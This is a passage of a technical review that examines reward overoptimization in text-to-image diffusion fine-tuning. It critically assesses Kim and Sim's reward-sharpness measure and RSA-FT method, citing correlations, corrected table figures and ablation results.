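| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

Plain GRPO clearly overoptimizes. GARDO avoids most of the damage and still reaches the highest training reward, but its two outside scores end slightly below where they started. The ordinary KL penalty gives the best outside scores and the lowest training reward of the four methods. We can't tell from these figures how GARDO and the KL penalty would compare if training had stopped at the same GenEval score.

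Other researchers change the reward itself. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that generators learn to produce unrealistic artifacts under every type of reward tested, and that adding a reward for avoiding artifacts reduces the problem. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward adversarially. It reports win rates of 70% for image quality with PickScore as the reward and 85.3% for aesthetics with a text-rendering reward, although some bias from the original rewards remains. Neither method involves measuring sharpness, so we can't tell from their success whether sharpness was the problem.

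### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which someone changes an image so slightly that people can't see the difference but a classifier gives the wrong answer. A generator trained on a reward model's gradient could learn to add similar changes to its own pictures. If so, it should end up in places where the score depends on tiny details of the image. To test this, they define reward sharpness as

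S₁ = E[r(x) − min r(x + ε)], with the minimum over all changes ε shorter than ρ,

where x is a generated image, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over images. The formula changes the pixels and leaves all the weights alone. Finding the exact minimum would take a long search, so they take a single step of length ρ straight downhill:

S₁ ≈ E[r(x) − r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)].

For a small ρ, this is about ρ times the average length of the gradient. The estimate therefore mostly measures slope and, like the gradient norm in weight space, misses the very top of a narrow peak.

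They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximize the reward from HPSv2, a preference model, using Clark and colleagues' DRaFT method and backpropagating through only the last denoising step. During training, they tracked the sharpness S₁ and scored the images with PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so the images tended to score worse when the reward was sharper.

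### How much the correlation shows

The data points come from different moments in one training run, so S₁ and the outside scores could correlate only because both drift over time. For example, if one quantity rises steadily and another falls with the square of time, their correlation is −0.97. The number of training steps might have predicted PickScore just as well as S₁ did.

The choice of estimate also favours a high correlation. Kim and Sim say in a footnote that they could have searched for the minimum with several steps, but found that one step "correlates best with generalization performance". More steps would normally come closer to the S₁ they defined, so the useful signal may be the length of the gradient rather than the worst drop nearby. Because they chose the one-step estimate after seeing how well it correlated, that correlation isn't an independent test of it.

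HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned CLIP models, while ImageReward is built on a different image–text model, BLIP. HPSv2 and PickScore are therefore more likely to share mistakes, which would hide overoptimization. The correlation with sharpness is weaker for ImageReward, the more independent of the two evaluators.

### Perturbing the image and the weights

Kim and Sim turn the measure into a training method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), which combines SAM with adversarial training, an older defence against adversarial attacks. For a loss L with weights w, adversarial training minimizes the average over inputs x of max L(w; x + δ), where the maximum is taken over changes δ of length at most ρ. SAM does the same with changes to the weights instead of the inputs. In a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight, either kind of change can have the same effect on the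 output. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, raising the weight by 0.1 or the input by 0.15 changes the output from 6 to 6.3. Larger networks lack this exact equivalence, but other researchers have described a similar duality between the two methods, and a 2020 method for training robust classifiers already used both.

Each training step of RSA-FT works as follows:

1. Generate an image from random noise and a prompt.
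2. Use the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels to find the small image change δ that lowers the score fastest.
3. Use the gradient with respect to the generator's weights to find the small weight change v that lowers the score fastest.
4. Generate the image again with weights w + v, add δ to it, and score the result.
5. Go back to w and update it in the direction that raises this lowered score.

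RSA-FT trains only the generator and keeps the reward model fixed, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches the network under attack to resist. To first order, the image half of the method replaces the score r(x) with r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, and the weight half subtracts a similar term for the gradient with respect to the weights. RSA-FT therefore closely resembles the gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues used for language models, but it adds a second penalty in pixel space, which isn't possible with text.

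### Results

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four methods that train a generator on the reward's gradient. DRaFT again uses only the last denoising step. AlignProp sends the gradient back through a random number of steps. ReFL stops the denoising early at a random point and jumps to an estimate of the finished image. DRTune makes a similar jump, but calculates gradients at steps spread across the whole process.

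HPSv2 was the training reward in every case. The table shows scores on the HPSv2 test prompts, without and then with RSA-FT.

| Generator and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5**, untrained | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
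| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| **SDXL**, untrained | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.92 |
| ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.04 → 1.11 |
| DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.10 → 1.21 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3**, untrained | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.12 |
| ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.15 → 1.17 |
| DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.16 → 1.21 |

Some of the paper's numbers are wrong. The HPSv2.1 and ImageReward gains listed for Stable Diffusion 3 repeat those for SDXL. The Stable Diffusion 3 scores imply HPSv2.1 gains of 0.21 for ReFL and 0.55 for DRTune, not the printed 1.45 and 1.38. The main results list an ImageReward score of 1.452 for DRTune with RSA-FT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the paper's text and ablation both give 0.903. For ReFL, the ablation gives 0.932, but the main results give 0.903.

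With the correct figures, every score in the table still improves, but most of the gains are small. The gains are even smaller on Flux, another recent generator, where RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1 by 0.16 to 0.26 points and ImageReward by 0.02 to 0.04. The tables have no error bars, so PickScore gains of 0.01 or 0.04 are hard to interpret. The researchers also chose the sizes of the two perturbations using the test prompts, which gives RSA-FT a slight advantage.

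The baselines show only mild overoptimization. PickScore fell below its value before training for AlignProp and for both methods on Stable Diffusion 3, but with RSA-FT it matched or exceeded that value. ImageReward improved in every baseline in the table. These experiments therefore offer limited evidence about severe overoptimization, such as the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw.

Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 trained with and without RSA-FT. The raters preferred the RSA-FT images in all eight comparisons, 57% to 65% of the time for visual quality and 57% to 68% for the match with the text. Kim and Sim describe the study as too small for firm conclusions, but it is the only part of the evidence that doesn't depend on another reward model. It doesn't show whether the baselines were overoptimized, because the raters compared the two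 trained generators with each other and not with the original model.

### Less overoptimization or better optimization?

The HPSv2 scores in the first column pose a problem for the flatness explanation because they rose along with the other scores. If RSA-FT only stopped the generator from exploiting HPSv2, we might expect HPSv2 scores to stay the same or fall while the others rose. RSA-FT may simply make training work better, and a generator that has learned more of what HPSv2 measures will usually score higher on other preference models too.

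AlignProp is the clearest example. It gained by far the most from RSA-FT, but it had hardly learned anything without it, raising HPSv2 by 1.4 points compared with 11.4 for ReFL. AlignProp often backpropagates through many denoising steps, and Clark and colleagues found that gradients tend to explode over that many steps. RSA-FT may therefore have helped by fixing unstable training. Even with RSA-FT, AlignProp scored lower on all three measures than ReFL did without it.

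One way to separate the two explanations is to measure how much the outside scores improve per point gained on HPSv2, starting from the untrained generator. The results in the table are mixed. For PickScore, this ratio is higher with RSA-FT in seven of the eight comparisons, rising from 0.04 to 0.14 with ReFL on SDXL, for example. For ImageReward, the ratio is higher in only five of the eight, and several of the differences are tiny. With DRaFT, the ImageReward ratio falls from 0.059 to 0.055.

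This comparison is somewhat unfair to RSA-FT, because outside scores tend to level off as the training reward rises, and RSA-FT always reached a higher training reward. Its steady ratio is therefore modest evidence in its favour, though the benefit again looks smaller when measured with ImageReward. Curves like those Zhang and colleagues used would settle the question by showing the outside scores at equal levels of HPSv2 throughout training. They would also show where quality peaks, which scores from finished generators can't.

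Some of RSA-FT's benefit might also come from keeping the model closer to the original generator, as a KL penalty does. Kim and Sim measured this distance with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. With ReFL, adding RSA-FT reduced FID from 76 to 49, which fits this explanation. With DRTune, FID rose from 89 to 93 and the scores still improved, so this can't be the whole explanation.

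### Which perturbation matters

The ablation tests each half of RSA-FT separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores for each method.

| Perturbation | DRaFT | AlignProp | ReFL | DRTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.87 / 0.126 | 25.12 / 0.032 | 34.95 / 0.794 | 34.93 / 0.842 |
| Image only | 27.30 / 0.182 | 30.98 / 0.453 | 35.67 / 0.868 | 35.09 / 0.878 |
| Weights only | 27.83 / 0.157 | 31.56 / 0.511 | 35.77 / 0.882 | 34.81 / 0.853 |
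| Both | 28.28 / 0.191 | 32.02 / 0.528 | 35.81 / 0.932 | 35.57 / 0.903 |

Making both changes gives the best result in every column. Either change alone lowered DRTune's PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and changing only the weights also lowered its HPSv2.1 score. These results contradict the paper's statement that each change improves all the scores by itself.

Perturbing only the weights worked about as well as perturbing only the image, and for AlignProp and ReFL it did better on both scores. If sharpness over pixels causes overoptimization, most of the improvement should come from perturbing the image. But perturbing the weights might also lower S₁ indirectly, by steering the generator toward images with flatter surroundings. Measuring S₁ in generators trained with each perturbation alone would test this, but Kim and Sim report S₁ only for ordinary training.

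The generator can also make the reward sharp over its weights, even if the reward model is smooth. By the chain rule, the slope of the reward over the weights depends on how fast the reward changes with the image and how fast the image changes with the weights. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) found that in generators that make a picture in only two steps, the map from a noisy image to a clean one is far from smooth, so a small change along the way can alter the picture drastically.

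### Units and distances

S₁ avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection, because rescaling the layers of the generator or the reward model changes neither the images nor their scores. The objection still applies to the weight half of RSA-FT, because Kim and Sim train low-rank adapters, which can be rescaled without changing the generator.

S₁ depends on how we measure distance between images. Suppose we double the width and height of an image by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block, and the reward model begins by averaging each block. The averaging recovers the original image, but the gradient is now spread over four times as many pixels and is half as long, so S₁ is about half as large for the same small ρ. This matters when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images 512 pixels wide, with SDXL, which makes them 1,024 pixels wide.

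Like the measures over weights, S₁ grows with the reward's scale. HPSv2.1 scores in these experiments are around 30 and ImageReward scores are around 1, so the two models' raw S₁ values aren't comparable.

The radius is also very small. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, so if ρ = 0.01 is the length of the whole change, as the formula implies, each number changes by about 0.00001 on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store.

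Such a small radius can reveal exploits that work like adversarial noise, but it can easily miss a broad bias. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes oversaturated colours as a common sign of reward hacking in image generators. Suppose a reward model's score rises steadily by 5 points as every colour value shifts by 0.1 towards stronger colour. The full shift has a length of about 89, roughly 9,000 times the radius. A shift in the same direction with a length equal to the radius would change the score by only 0.0006 points. S₁ would be close to zero and RSA-FT would barely resist the bias, just as a gradient penalty would miss a language model's drift toward longer answers.

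Kim and Sim suggest averaging the reward over random noise instead of taking the lowest nearby score, but they didn't test this. Averaging over larger changes might catch more exploits, but it could blur details that people care about. In their tests with DRTune on Stable Diffusion 3, increasing the radius for images from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered all three scores.

### Flat generators without a reward

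In *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) studied the surface of the denoising loss used in a diffusion model's original training, which measures how well the model predicts the noise in an image. They found that this surface was already quite flat, and that SAM needed much larger perturbations than usual to make it flatter. On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered the average loss under random weight changes from 0.097 to 0.063, while two common ways of averaging the weights over training gave 0.099.

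Flatness clearly helped when the weights were rounded from 32 bits to 8. The ordinary model's FID, measured here against real images, rose from 34.5 to 48.0, while the SAM model's stayed at about 9. We should expect this, because rounding is a small change to the weights.

The effect on image quality was less consistent. Averaging the weights improved FID on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-10, the only one with flatness measurements, it did not make the loss surface flatter. SAM improved FID a great deal on CIFAR-10 but worsened it from 7.5 to 12.4 on a dataset of faces, with 100 denoising steps. The denoising loss contains no reward, so a generator can have a flat denoising loss before reward training and still exploit the reward model during it.
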